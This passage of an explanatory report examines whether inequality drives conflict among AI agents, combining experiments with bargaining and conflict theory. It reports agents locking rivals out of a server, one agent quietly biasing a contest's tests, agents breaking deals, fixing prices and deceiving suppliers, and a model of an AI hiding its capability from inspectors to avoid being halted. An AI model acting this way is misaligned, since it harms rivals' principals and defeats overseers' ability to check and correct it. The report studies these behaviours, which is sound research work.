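In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force and only later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, so the 98% figure does not mean that the model avoided conflict. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner. Even if it ends in a truce, a lockout matters more in a real company than in an experiment, because the server may be out of use in the meantime.

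The rivals in these fights were copies of one model with equivalent tasks, so inequality did not cause the conflict. Their orders alone were enough to set them against each other. But the fights created inequality, because an agent that locked out the other two gained sole control of the server. Someone who saw only the outcome might wrongly conclude that the inequality had started the conflict.

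Some Mythos 5 agents proposed a more orderly way to choose a winner. They would hold a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and everyone would agree to accept the result. In one case, the agent using the programming language Rust expected Rust to win. It looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own version, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". The others agreed to the contest, lost and gave up the server.

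A biased contest may still be better for everyone than hours of sabotage, but this one left the losing agents' principals with nothing, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted the terms. The agents had equal votes on whether to hold the contest, but the one that wrote the rules had an advantage. This resembles the earlier problem of unequal knowledge between identical agents, because the proposer had thought about which tests it would win and the others apparently had not.

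### Fighting over food

Before agents could use language, DeepMind researchers Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents in a simple video game called Gathering, described in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The agents earned points by collecting apples, and either could fire a beam at the other. Two hits removed the target from the game for a while. Hits earned no points, but removing the other agent left more apples for the shooter. The agents learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce.

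Agents with larger neural networks fired more in Gathering. In a second game, Wolfpack, two hunters received more reward if they were close together when one caught the prey, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. So greater capability led to more or less conflict, depending on which behaviour was both rewarded and harder to learn.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied a resource that agents can destroy. Apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and stopped growing in any patch that the agents picked clean. The agents first learned to harvest efficiently, which ruined the supply for everyone. Later they learned to use the beam to keep others away, and the apples recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at once. Keeping others away protected the resource, but it could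 also make harvests more unequal where an agent could easily defend an area.

These agents started with no useful behaviour and learned from rewards over a very large number of steps. Agents built on language models already have habits from their training, so they may attack or share in their first encounter. They can also make promises and threats, and rewording their instructions can change what they do.

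Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, ran a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic 1996 model in which simple agents compete for food. They put language-model agents on a 30 by 30 grid without telling them to try to survive. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, while a food source gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

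Masumori and Ikegami put up to 60 agents in a world with food. GPT-4o agents often shared and sometimes attacked, while agents on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini never attacked. In a version with two food-rich areas, agents gathered around both, and at times those in one area moved in step with each other but not with those in the other. The researchers describe these as distinct social groups but did not report any fighting between them.

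In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They ran the test with eight models, first with the standard instructions and then with one extra sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacks, standard instructions | Attacks, with the "game" sentence | Sharing, standard instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
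| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |

The other three models, GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models, neither attacked nor shared under the standard instructions.

Again, both agents used the same model and had the same energy, so scarcity was enough to produce attacks without any inequality. An attack also could not keep the attacker alive for long. An agent that had 20 units of energy and stayed still would survive for about 20 steps, and taking its neighbour's energy would at most double that.

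Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's response to the "game" sentence as evidence that its aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. Another explanation is that the model was imitating how people behave in survival stories, and imitated something else when the setting became a game. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the evidence is weak. The published percentages and averages fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

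The results also don't support Masumori and Ikegami's claim that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the harshest test, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of its trials. The model's maker seems to have mattered more than its size. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, is much closer to what most commercial agents will do than killing a neighbour for food is. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals for a simulated year. The agents can email one another, trade and transfer money, and the one with the most money at the end wins.

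In July 2026, Andon Labs ran the Arena six times with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In one case described by Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell water for less than $2.15 a bottle. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

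Across the six runs, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus also sold goods wholesale to its rivals. It offered them discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus recognised that price-fixing might break US competition law but later moved towards similar arrangements.

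Opus broke agreements but still finished behind Sol. According to the news aggregator TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* records that Opus had earned more than Sol when each model ran a machine alone, about $11,200 against $9,600. Opus was therefore better at running a business alone but not clearly better at competing, though a $400 difference over six runs could easily be luck.

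In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games with three newer models and published the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. All three models earned less when they competed, but the best one's earnings fell the most, so the gap between them narrowed. The Gini coefficient of their balances fell from 0.10 when they worked alone to about 0.07 in the Arena. The agents shared a pool of customers, and even the weakest made a good profit, whereas direct competition can widen gaps when the winner takes everything. The narrowing may not be reliable because there were only four games.

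Andon Labs found that these three models did not collude, though all of them deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. Behavior has varied a lot between model versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that took part in fewer price cartels than its predecessors but also earned less. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the benchmark provides individual observations more than a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy models are.

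Some of the clearest examples of an agent exploiting a rival's weakness come from earlier rounds. Futurism reports that in February, Claude Opus 4.6 directed competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to those that urgently needed stock. In June, Claude Fable 5 planned to dictate a competitor's prices by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain," according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

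This kind of exploitation need not lead to a fight. A competitor with an empty vending machine may be better off buying overpriced chocolate than having nothing to sell, so it has reason to accept the price until it finds another supplier.

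## Does inequality give groups of machines a reason to fight?

A fight usually destroys something that the two sides could have divided. If both can foresee the likely outcome, they could agree on a similar division without fighting and avoid that loss. Political scientists have long asked why states go to war anyway. Their answers are mostly theoretical and were developed for states, but they also suggest when groups of AI agents might fight.

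### Deals that beat fighting

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes the problem with a simple model. Suppose two groups of agents, A and B, both want the same 100 units of computing power. If they fight, A has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 units, whether or not it wins. Fighting would therefore get A an average of 70 − 10 = 60 units and B an average of 30 − 10 = 20, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 60 and 80 units to fighting.

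More generally, let the total be 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ be the two sides' costs. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. With costs of 10 units each, it moves as A gets stronger:

| A's chance of winning | Units for A that both sides prefer to fighting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 to 60 |
| 70% | 60 to 80 |
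| 95% | 85 to 100 |

Inequality moves the range without removing it. In the last row, B would lose 5 units on average by fighting, so it cannot credibly threaten to fight and would accept nothing rather than do so.

Conflict is more likely when the current division doesn't match the two sides' strength. If A has a 70% chance of winning but only 50 of the 100 units, it can gain by fighting, whereas neither side can gain if A already has 70. An equal split between groups of unequal strength is therefore less stable than one that matches their strength. Even with an equal split, A and B don't need to fight, because B would do better by handing over some of its units than by fighting.

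This result holds only if both sides know the odds, don't enjoy gambling, can divide the prize finely, and keep to whatever they agree. Fearon argues that rational rivals fight mainly because they have private information they can't credibly share, or because they can't bind themselves to keep a deal (a commitment problem).

### When one side is about to get stronger

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide in each of five rounds. A fight settles all the remaining rounds, and each side loses a total of 20 units by fighting. The sides are equally strong at first, so B can expect 230 units from fighting immediately (half of 500, minus 20).

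Now suppose B's chance of winning will drop to 10% in the second round and stay there. A fight over the remaining 400 units would then be worth only 40 − 20 = 20 to B, so A could keep the peace from that round on by giving B 20 units in total. In the first round, A can offer at most all 100 units. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to B, which is less than B expects to gain by fighting now.

If B's chance of winning will drop only to 45%, it could still expect 180 − 20 = 160 units from a later fight. Peace can then give B up to 260 units, more than the 230 it expects from attacking now. If its chance will fall below 37.5%, B is better off attacking while the odds are still even.

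A would also like to avoid this fight, which is worth only 230 to it. It could promise B all 100 units in the first round and 35 in each of the others, which would give B 240 in total and A 260. But once B's chance was down to 10%, A could cut the later payments to a total of 20, and B could do no better than accept. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise unless something forces A to keep it.

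The calculation assumes that A will later concede only what B could obtain by force. But A might concede more because it values its reputation with other groups, cares what happens to B, or is in the habit of sharing. Many of the agents in Chen's experiments, for example, kept splitting points evenly when they had seen others do so.

Fearon points out that the declining side in this situation isn't afraid of being attacked later. It is afraid of the peace it will have to accept. His own version has no final round. If δ is the weight each side gives to the next round relative to the current one, and A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, B fights when:

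δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*ᴮ(1 − δ)²

A large rise in A's strength makes this more likely, while a high cost of fighting makes it less likely.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. In the five-round example, a sudden drop in B's chance of winning from 50% to 10% leads to a fight. If B's chance instead falls to 40% in the second round, 25% in the third and 10% in the fourth, peace is possible throughout. The value of fighting for B never drops by more than 100 units from one round to the next, so A can always hand over enough to compensate B for waiting. A group that suddenly gets a much better model may therefore threaten peace more than one that gains the same advantage slowly.

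Fears of this kind contributed to the First World War. German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power, and Fearon thinks this worry made them more willing to risk war in 1914, though it was not the only cause. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to states competing to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. It concludes that there is a significant risk of one state attacking a rival before the rival succeeds.

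Another difficulty is that computing power is a source of strength as well as the thing in dispute. If B gives A some computing power today, A may be better able to demand more tomorrow. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands partly because it expected further demands, and the two countries went to war. Fearon adds that this problem should cause a war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply increases one side's chances of winning. Groups can usually transfer computing power in very small amounts, so they may be able to avoid the problem. A rising group could also give away part of its new capacity to reassure the other, as European powers sometimes did with territory.

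### The advantage of striking first

A commitment problem can also arise when neither side is getting stronger. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot.

In the original example, suppose A's chance of winning is 85% if it attacks first but only 60% if B does. A can expect 75 units from a surprise attack, and B can expect 30. Satisfying both would take 105 units, but there are only 100. Some agreements are still better for both sides than a fight, but under any of them, at least one side can gain from a surprise attack.

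Striking by surprise could give a software agent a large advantage over others. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible orders, one could sometimes take control of the server by locking the others out. Backups, or an administrator who can quickly reverse a lockout, would reduce this advantage.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of a surprise attack often causes war by itself. European governments believed this advantage was large in 1914, but they had been at peace with the same weapons before July. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides prefer to war, which makes other disagreements harder to settle.

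### Hidden strength

Suppose A doesn't know how much a fight would cost B. There is a 70% chance that the cost is 25 units and a 30% chance that it is 10. A still has a 70% chance of winning, and its own cost is still 10.

If A demands 80 units, B will accept regardless of its costs. If A demands 95, B will accept only if its costs are high, which has a 70% chance. Otherwise they fight, and A can expect 60. On average, the tougher demand gives A 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 units, which is more than 80, so A takes a 30% risk of a fight that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

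B could say that war would do it little harm, but it would want to say so even if the harm would be great, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, where A makes one demand and does not choose it at random, statements that B can make without penalty don't change A's demand or the risk of war.

Proving strength can reduce it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. Russia would not have believed a simple claim of strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have made the attack less likely to succeed. Similarly, if an agent proved it could break into a rival's server by showing how, the rival could then fix the weakness.

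A weak group may fight even when it expects to lose. If it faces many possible opponents, fighting one could persuade the others that attacking it would bring serious losses. Fearon uses this reasoning to explain why small states and groups sometimes resist much larger ones.

Hidden information doesn't always lead to war, and it is hard to predict when it will. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

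### Prizes that are hard to divide

Even if groups can divide computing power into small units, a task may require a large block. If A and B each need 90 of the 100 units to finish a job, a split of 70 and 30 is useless to both. They also can't share a server that can run only one program if they want to run different ones.

Fearon does not find this a convincing cause of war, because rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. If A and B draw lots for the 100 units and A has a 70% chance of winning, the draw is worth 70 to A and 30 to B. That is 10 units more for each than they could expect from a fight with the same odds.

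But if A loses the draw, it can still fight. It would then be choosing between nothing and an expected 60 units, so B can't rely on A to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are therefore a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war. For groups of machines, the practical question would be whether something outside their control, such as the server's operator, could enforce the draw.

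### Why the poorer side may fight harder

Richer groups can field more force, but Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their relative position through conflict because they have a reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

Suppose one group has 60 units of computing power and another has 40. Each divides its units between useful work and force. The output of the useful work goes into a common pool, and each side captures a share of the pool in proportion to the force it used. If they spend *F*₁ and *F*₂ on force, the first side ends up with:

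*F*₁ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂) × (100 − *F*₁ − *F*₂)

Each side's best choice depends on the other's. The choices are stable when both spend 25 units, which leaves a pool of 50 and gives each side 25. The richer side could spend more but would not gain by it. If it spent 35, it would capture 58% of the pool, but the pool would shrink to 40, so it would get only about 23.

The richer group went from 60 units to 25 and the poorer group from 40 to 25. Both would have been better off keeping what they had, but the gap between them closed. The poorer group spent 62.5% of its resources on force, and the richer group spent about 42%.

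The result changes if superior force is more decisive. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a worked version of the model, shows how to represent this by raising each side's force to a power *m*, so that the first side's share is *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*). If one side has twice as much force, it captures twice as much as the other when *m* is 1, but 16 times as much when *m* is 4. For the groups with 60 and 40 units, the outcomes are approximately:

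| *m* | Richer side spends | Poorer side spends | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 43.6 | 40 | 10.9 | 5.4 |

Increasing the decisiveness, *m*, up to 4 only makes the conflict more wasteful. Above 4, the poorer side has no more units to spend, and the richer side's advantage grows. When *m* is 8, the richer side starts with one and a half times as much as the poorer side and ends up with twice as much.

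Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) note in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that economists typically assume *m* is no higher than 1. Economists choose this limit to ensure the model has a stable solution, so it isn't evidence that real conflicts are indecisive. A lockout that gives one agent sole control of a server might be very decisive.

An advantage in capability, such as better weapons, can also help a side more in a conflict than an advantage in resources. In a version of the formula that Skaperdas and Vaidya describe, one side's force can be more effective per unit than the other's. If each unit of the richer side's force is four times as effective and *m* is 1, the richer side spends about 17 units and ends up with about 33, while the poorer side spends 33 and ends up with about 17.

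Groups of machines can be in conflict without openly fighting. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict broadly enough to include lobbying and lawsuits, and argue that even a peaceful settlement reflects what each side could do if the talks failed. Two groups of agents might therefore devote half their computing power to preparing for attack and defence, even if they never fight.

Two groups of machines may be unable to disarm together. In Hirshleifer's model, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, so if neither side has any force, the first to acquire a tiny amount captures everything. But Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* also considers contests that depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts. A tiny amount of force then brings only a tiny advantage, so both sides may do best by not arming.

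### Fighting over what is fair

Two groups can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because they have different ideas of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem.

In one game, two agents each choose between two options. If both choose the first, one agent gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 points each. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

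Suppose one option gives two parties 4 points and 1 point, and another gives them 2 points each. An agent that wants the highest total will choose the first option, which gives 5 points against 4. An agent that wants the worst-off party to do as well as possible will choose the second. If two companies train their agents separately to follow these different standards, the agents may never agree, although both standards are reasonable. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, favours a fair coin toss between the options. The toss gives expected scores of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone.

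Inequality is central to this disagreement. If one agent valued the options at 3 and 2 points and the other valued them at 2 and 3, every impartial standard would select the coin toss. When the two sides' positions are not symmetric, reasonable standards can select different outcomes.

Even two well-known bargaining rules can conflict. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of one side using Nash's solution and the other using the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could gain. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time, neither gets anything without a deal, and the first can use at most 60 hours. Nash's solution gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first 37.5 hours and the second 62.5, so each gets 62.5% of its maximum. If each agent insists on the rule that favours it,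 they demand 112.5 hours in total.

Stastny and colleagues found that common learning methods failed to cooperate when the agents had different standards. Agents that could switch between standards cooperated significantly more. But an agent that accepts any reasonable standard gives others a reason to insist on the one that suits them best. An agent that never gives way is harder to exploit but gets nothing when it meets another like itself.

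The agents in these games could lose a deal but had no way to attack. Fearon's model shows how a lost deal could lead to a fight. A 50–50 split lies inside the bargaining range, the set of deals both sides prefer to fighting, when A and B are equally strong, but not when A has a 70% chance of winning. If B then refuses anything less than half because it considers only an equal split fair, A can expect more from a fight than from B's terms.

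### Could machines avoid these problems?

Advanced AI systems might be better than states at avoiding wasteful fights. One system could inspect another's code to check its strength and intentions, which would help with private information. It could also modify its own code so that it had to keep a promise, which would solve the commitment problem. In the five-round example, A could lock in its payments of 100 units followed by 35 per round, and both sides would do better than by fighting.

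The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) and its companion post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, consider why artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which can match people at most intellectual tasks, might fight. There might be no available outcome that all of them prefer to conflict, for example if one wants to harm another. They might also become capable of fighting before they are capable of avoiding it.

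According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, making each system try to do what its overseers want would not be enough to prevent conflicts that the overseers oppose. A loyal agent might still be bad at cooperating, or misunderstand which compromises its overseers would accept.

Binding promises can even cause a fight if agents make them separately. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and each irreversibly commits to fight unless it gets 55 of the 100 units. Either demand alone would be acceptable to the other side, which would get 45 by agreeing and could expect only 40 from fighting. But the two demands add up to 110, so they cannot both be met. Each side has a reason to commit first, hoping the other will give way, and if both commit at the same moment, a fight becomes unavoidable.

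Inspection has limits too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and a more capable AI, so applying its results to two groups of machines is an extrapolation. In one part of the model, highly capable AIs are not too common, and humans would stop one if they recognised it. The AI then hides its ability if it expects to gain more than it gives up by hiding. For example, if continuing is worth 100 units to the AI and inspectors detect 60% of attempts to hide, it hides whenever doing so means giving up fewer than 40 units. AIs that care about humans also hide, so successful concealment doesn't reveal whether an AI is hostile.

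Mohseni also examines what happens when humans can halt an AI before it becomes stronger. If the AI can bind itself to future terms, humans halt it only when no later deal would be better for both sides. But someone has to enforce those terms against an AI that may later be able to outwit the enforcer. The terms also depend on each side's strength at the time of the agreement, so the weaker side does best to negotiate early.

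Goodwill might substitute for a binding promise, but it may have to be almost complete. Mohseni works through an example with many combinations of later bargaining power and independence from humans. When the AI gave no weight to human welfare, humans halted it in 65% of the combinations even though both sides could have done better. That share rose to 86% when the weight was 0.8 out of 1, then fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. Moderate goodwill made these halts more common because it gave humans a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose later. The percentages depend on the combinations Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

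### Strong groups and competing weak ones

A strong group may be able to get what it wants without fighting if several weaker ones compete to supply it. Mohseni proves this for an AI that needs something from humans and can get it from any of several identical groups. The proof depends only on how the suppliers set their prices, so it should also apply to groups of machines.

Suppose a powerful group of agents needs a data feed that is worth 100 units to it, and cannot get the data any other way. A weaker group can supply the feed, and gets 10 units if there is no deal. If it is the only supplier, Nash's bargaining solution gives it 55. If a second group can supply the same feed and both ask for 55, either can win the deal by asking for 54. The other can then ask for 53, and so on until the price reaches 10. The powerful group then keeps 90 units, however badly it needs the data.

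The suppliers undercut one another because each would rather sell at a low price than not sell at all, so the strong group doesn't have to threaten anyone or turn the suppliers against each other. The suppliers could avoid this by negotiating together. That might be easy for similar agents, since Anthropic's pricing agents began to collude almost at once when they could talk privately.

The arrangement also gives the weaker groups a reason to attack each other. A supplier that disabled its only competitor could raise its price from 10 to 55 units. Mohseni does not model attacks between suppliers, so this is speculative, but it suggests that inequality between a buyer and its suppliers could cause conflict among equal suppliers.

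Peace can also leave a weak group worse off than if it had never met the strong one. Suppose B had 40 units of computing power before A arrived. If a fight with A would now leave B with 20 on average, B would accept a deal for 21. Mohseni distinguishes what a party has before any interaction from what it gets if bargaining fails, because bargaining guarantees a party only the second. So the absence of fighting doesn't show that the weaker side has been treated fairly.

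In the model, a weaker party has two sources of leverage over a stronger one that doesn't care about it. It can supply something the stronger party needs, and it can harm the stronger party. If the stronger party can produce 90% of its output alone and has nothing to fear from a conflict, it will give up at most 10% of its resources to keep the weaker party's cooperation.

### Is equal strength more peaceful?

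Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether a balance of power prevents war. Equally strong sides may avoid war because neither can expect an easy victory, but a large imbalance may also prevent it because the weaker side has good reason to give in. In Fearon's basic model, these effects cancel out because a stronger side expects more from fighting but also gets more from a deal. The bargaining range stays equally wide until one side is so strong that it can take everything.

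When each side is uncertain about the other's strength, peace is more likely if their strengths are unequal, at least when force is decisive. Suppose each side secretly has 15% more force than its rival believes, a fight over 100 units costs each side 10 units, and *m* is 4 in the formula for dividing the prize. In this example, the formula gives each side's chance of winning the whole prize.

| Actual strength | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Units for A that both prefer to fighting |
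|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 64% | 64% | None |
| A three times as strong | 99% | 2% | 89 to 100 |

A small hidden advantage is enough to make both groups expect to win when they are equally strong, but it hardly affects the odds when one is three times as strong as the other. If *m* is 1, equally matched groups can still agree on any split that gives A between about 44 and 56 units. The example exaggerates the danger for fully rational groups, which would allow for the possibility that their rival was also hiding something.

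Groups are therefore probably less likely to fight when one is clearly much stronger than when they are closely matched and can't judge each other's strength. But the weaker group may get almost nothing, and if its strength is easy to verify, it would be better off as an equal.

Moving from one situation to the other could be dangerous. In the five-round example, suppose A starts with a 90% chance of winning and can expect 430 units from fighting immediately. If its chance will fall to 50% in the second round, peace can give it at most 280 units, so it attacks before it loses its lead.

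A would attack if its second-round chance were below 87.5%, whereas a group that started at 50% could tolerate a fall to 37.5%. The dominant group already expects most of each round's 100 units, so its rival has little left to offer as compensation.

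## Do AI agents react to being treated unequally?

In Fearon's model, rational rivals fight only when they expect to do better by fighting. But people sometimes accept a loss to punish someone who has treated them badly, so resentment can start conflicts that purely rational rivals would avoid. Inequality could have this effect among AI agents only if they resented unfair treatment, or at least acted as if they did. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from simple games that economists designed for people.

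### Inequity aversion

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) reviews experiments in which most proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum and almost none offered less than 20%. Responders often refused low offers, even when the stakes were fairly high, whereas a responder who cared only about money would have accepted any positive offer.

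Fehr and Schmidt explain this by inequity aversion, a willingness to give up some of one's own gain to avoid an unequal outcome. If two players receive *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, the outcome is worth this much to player *i*:

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α × max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β × max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

The α penalty applies when the player is behind and the β penalty when it is ahead, so α is often called envy and β guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also keep β below 1, because a player with a β of 1 would throw money away to reduce its lead.

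Suppose the proposer offers 20 out of 100 and the responder has an α of 0.5. The proposer would keep 80, so the gap is 60 and accepting is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. Refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses. The lowest offer it would accept is:

*x* = 100α / (1 + 2α)

The lowest offer the responder accepts is 25 when α is 0.5. It rises with α but never reaches 50, so even an extremely envious responder accepts an equal split.

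This kind of envy encourages agents to destroy resources more than to seize them. In the earlier example of two groups disputing 100 units of computing power, B had a 30% chance of winning and each side lost 10 units by fighting, so a selfish B would accept 20 units. If B has an α of 0.5 and no guilt, a victory is worth 90 to it and a defeat −60, because defeat also leaves it 100 units behind. The average is −15, the same as the value to B of a peaceful share of 17.5 units, so the envious B would settle for slightly less than the selfish one. But if B could destroy all 100 units, leaving both sides with nothing, it would rather do that than accept fewer than 25, whereas a selfish B would accept any offer.

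Competition can also stop envy from affecting behavior. When several players compete for one deal, a player who refuses it doesn't prevent the unequal outcome, because another player accepts. Fehr and Schmidt show that a single selfish player can then lead many very envious ones to behave selfishly too. Weak suppliers that undercut one another to serve a powerful buyer could be in this position, however much they minded the price.

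### How low an offer will a language model accept?

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) put six language models in both roles, with sums from $10 to $10,000. As responders, the models stated the lowest share they would accept, or that the person they were advising should accept. The table gives averages across all sums and types of player. The last column is the α at which the formula gives the same lowest share.

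| Model | Average offer as proposer | Lowest acceptable share as responder | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Estimates of α for people are typically between 0.6 and 1.0, which implies refusing anything below about 27% to 33%. Four of the models would accept much less, and the two smallest would require more. Araujo and Uhlig ran every model except GPT-5-mini on a laptop, so these results may not apply to the large commercial models behind most agents.

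The averages also hide large differences between versions of the question. The small Llama model usually rejected offers below half, but when it played for itself against another AI, its threshold was about 23% of $10 and fell towards zero as the sum grew. The large Llama model's threshold against another AI rose from about 2% of $10 to roughly half of $10,000, while against a person it accepted almost any offer at the higher stakes. Since even two models from the same company differed this much, it is hard to say in general whether language models tolerate more unfairness from machines or from people.

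As proposers, four of the six models offered people 7 to 27 percentage points more than they offered AI systems, while Gemma offered people about 24 points less. The large Llama model's offers depended far more on whom it was playing for than on its opponent. It offered about 92% of the money when it played for itself but advised people to offer about 20%.

Generous offers may only be a precaution against refusal, even if they look like guilt. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9, to make acceptance more likely. In the revised summary of their study, Araujo and Uhlig attribute the very generous offers to this concern. The dictator game tests this explanation because the other player cannot refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten models play both games. Only five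 offered more when the other side could refuse, so the other five were apparently not adjusting their offers to that risk.

This makes it hard to estimate guilt from the ultimatum game. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) estimated an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.54 for Google's small Gemma-7B model from its offers and refusals. They conclude that the model minds being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the human pattern. But the estimate of β is doubtful, because a selfish proposer trying to avoid refusal would also offer nearly half. The α looks too high, because Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer, including 1 unit out of 10, and a responder that does this can't have an α above 0.125. The sums ran from 2 to 10 units in whole numbers, so in the smallest games even the lowest positive offer was a large share.

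An agent that refuses a bad offer gives up money its principal would have received. People seem to tolerate this. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people did not find it less appropriate for a language model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to refuse it.

### Learned and assigned refusals

The ultimatum game is one of the best-known experiments in economics, and language models' training data includes a lot of writing about it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) put models into a sad or disgusted mood before offering them every possible unfair split. Most of the models refused more often, as people do in the same moods. The paper suggests that this may be because human results from the game are well represented in the training data. Similarly, Bose found that one model in the conformity experiment conformed mainly when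 the prompt named the study.

A refusal that a model learned from human text can still cost the other side money, but it is hard to predict whether the model will also refuse in a setting that doesn't resemble the game. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, which were less recognisable, GPT-5-mini reached agreement with the stronger GPT-5.2 every time. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5-mini tolerates inequality, since it still got at least a third of the gains on average.

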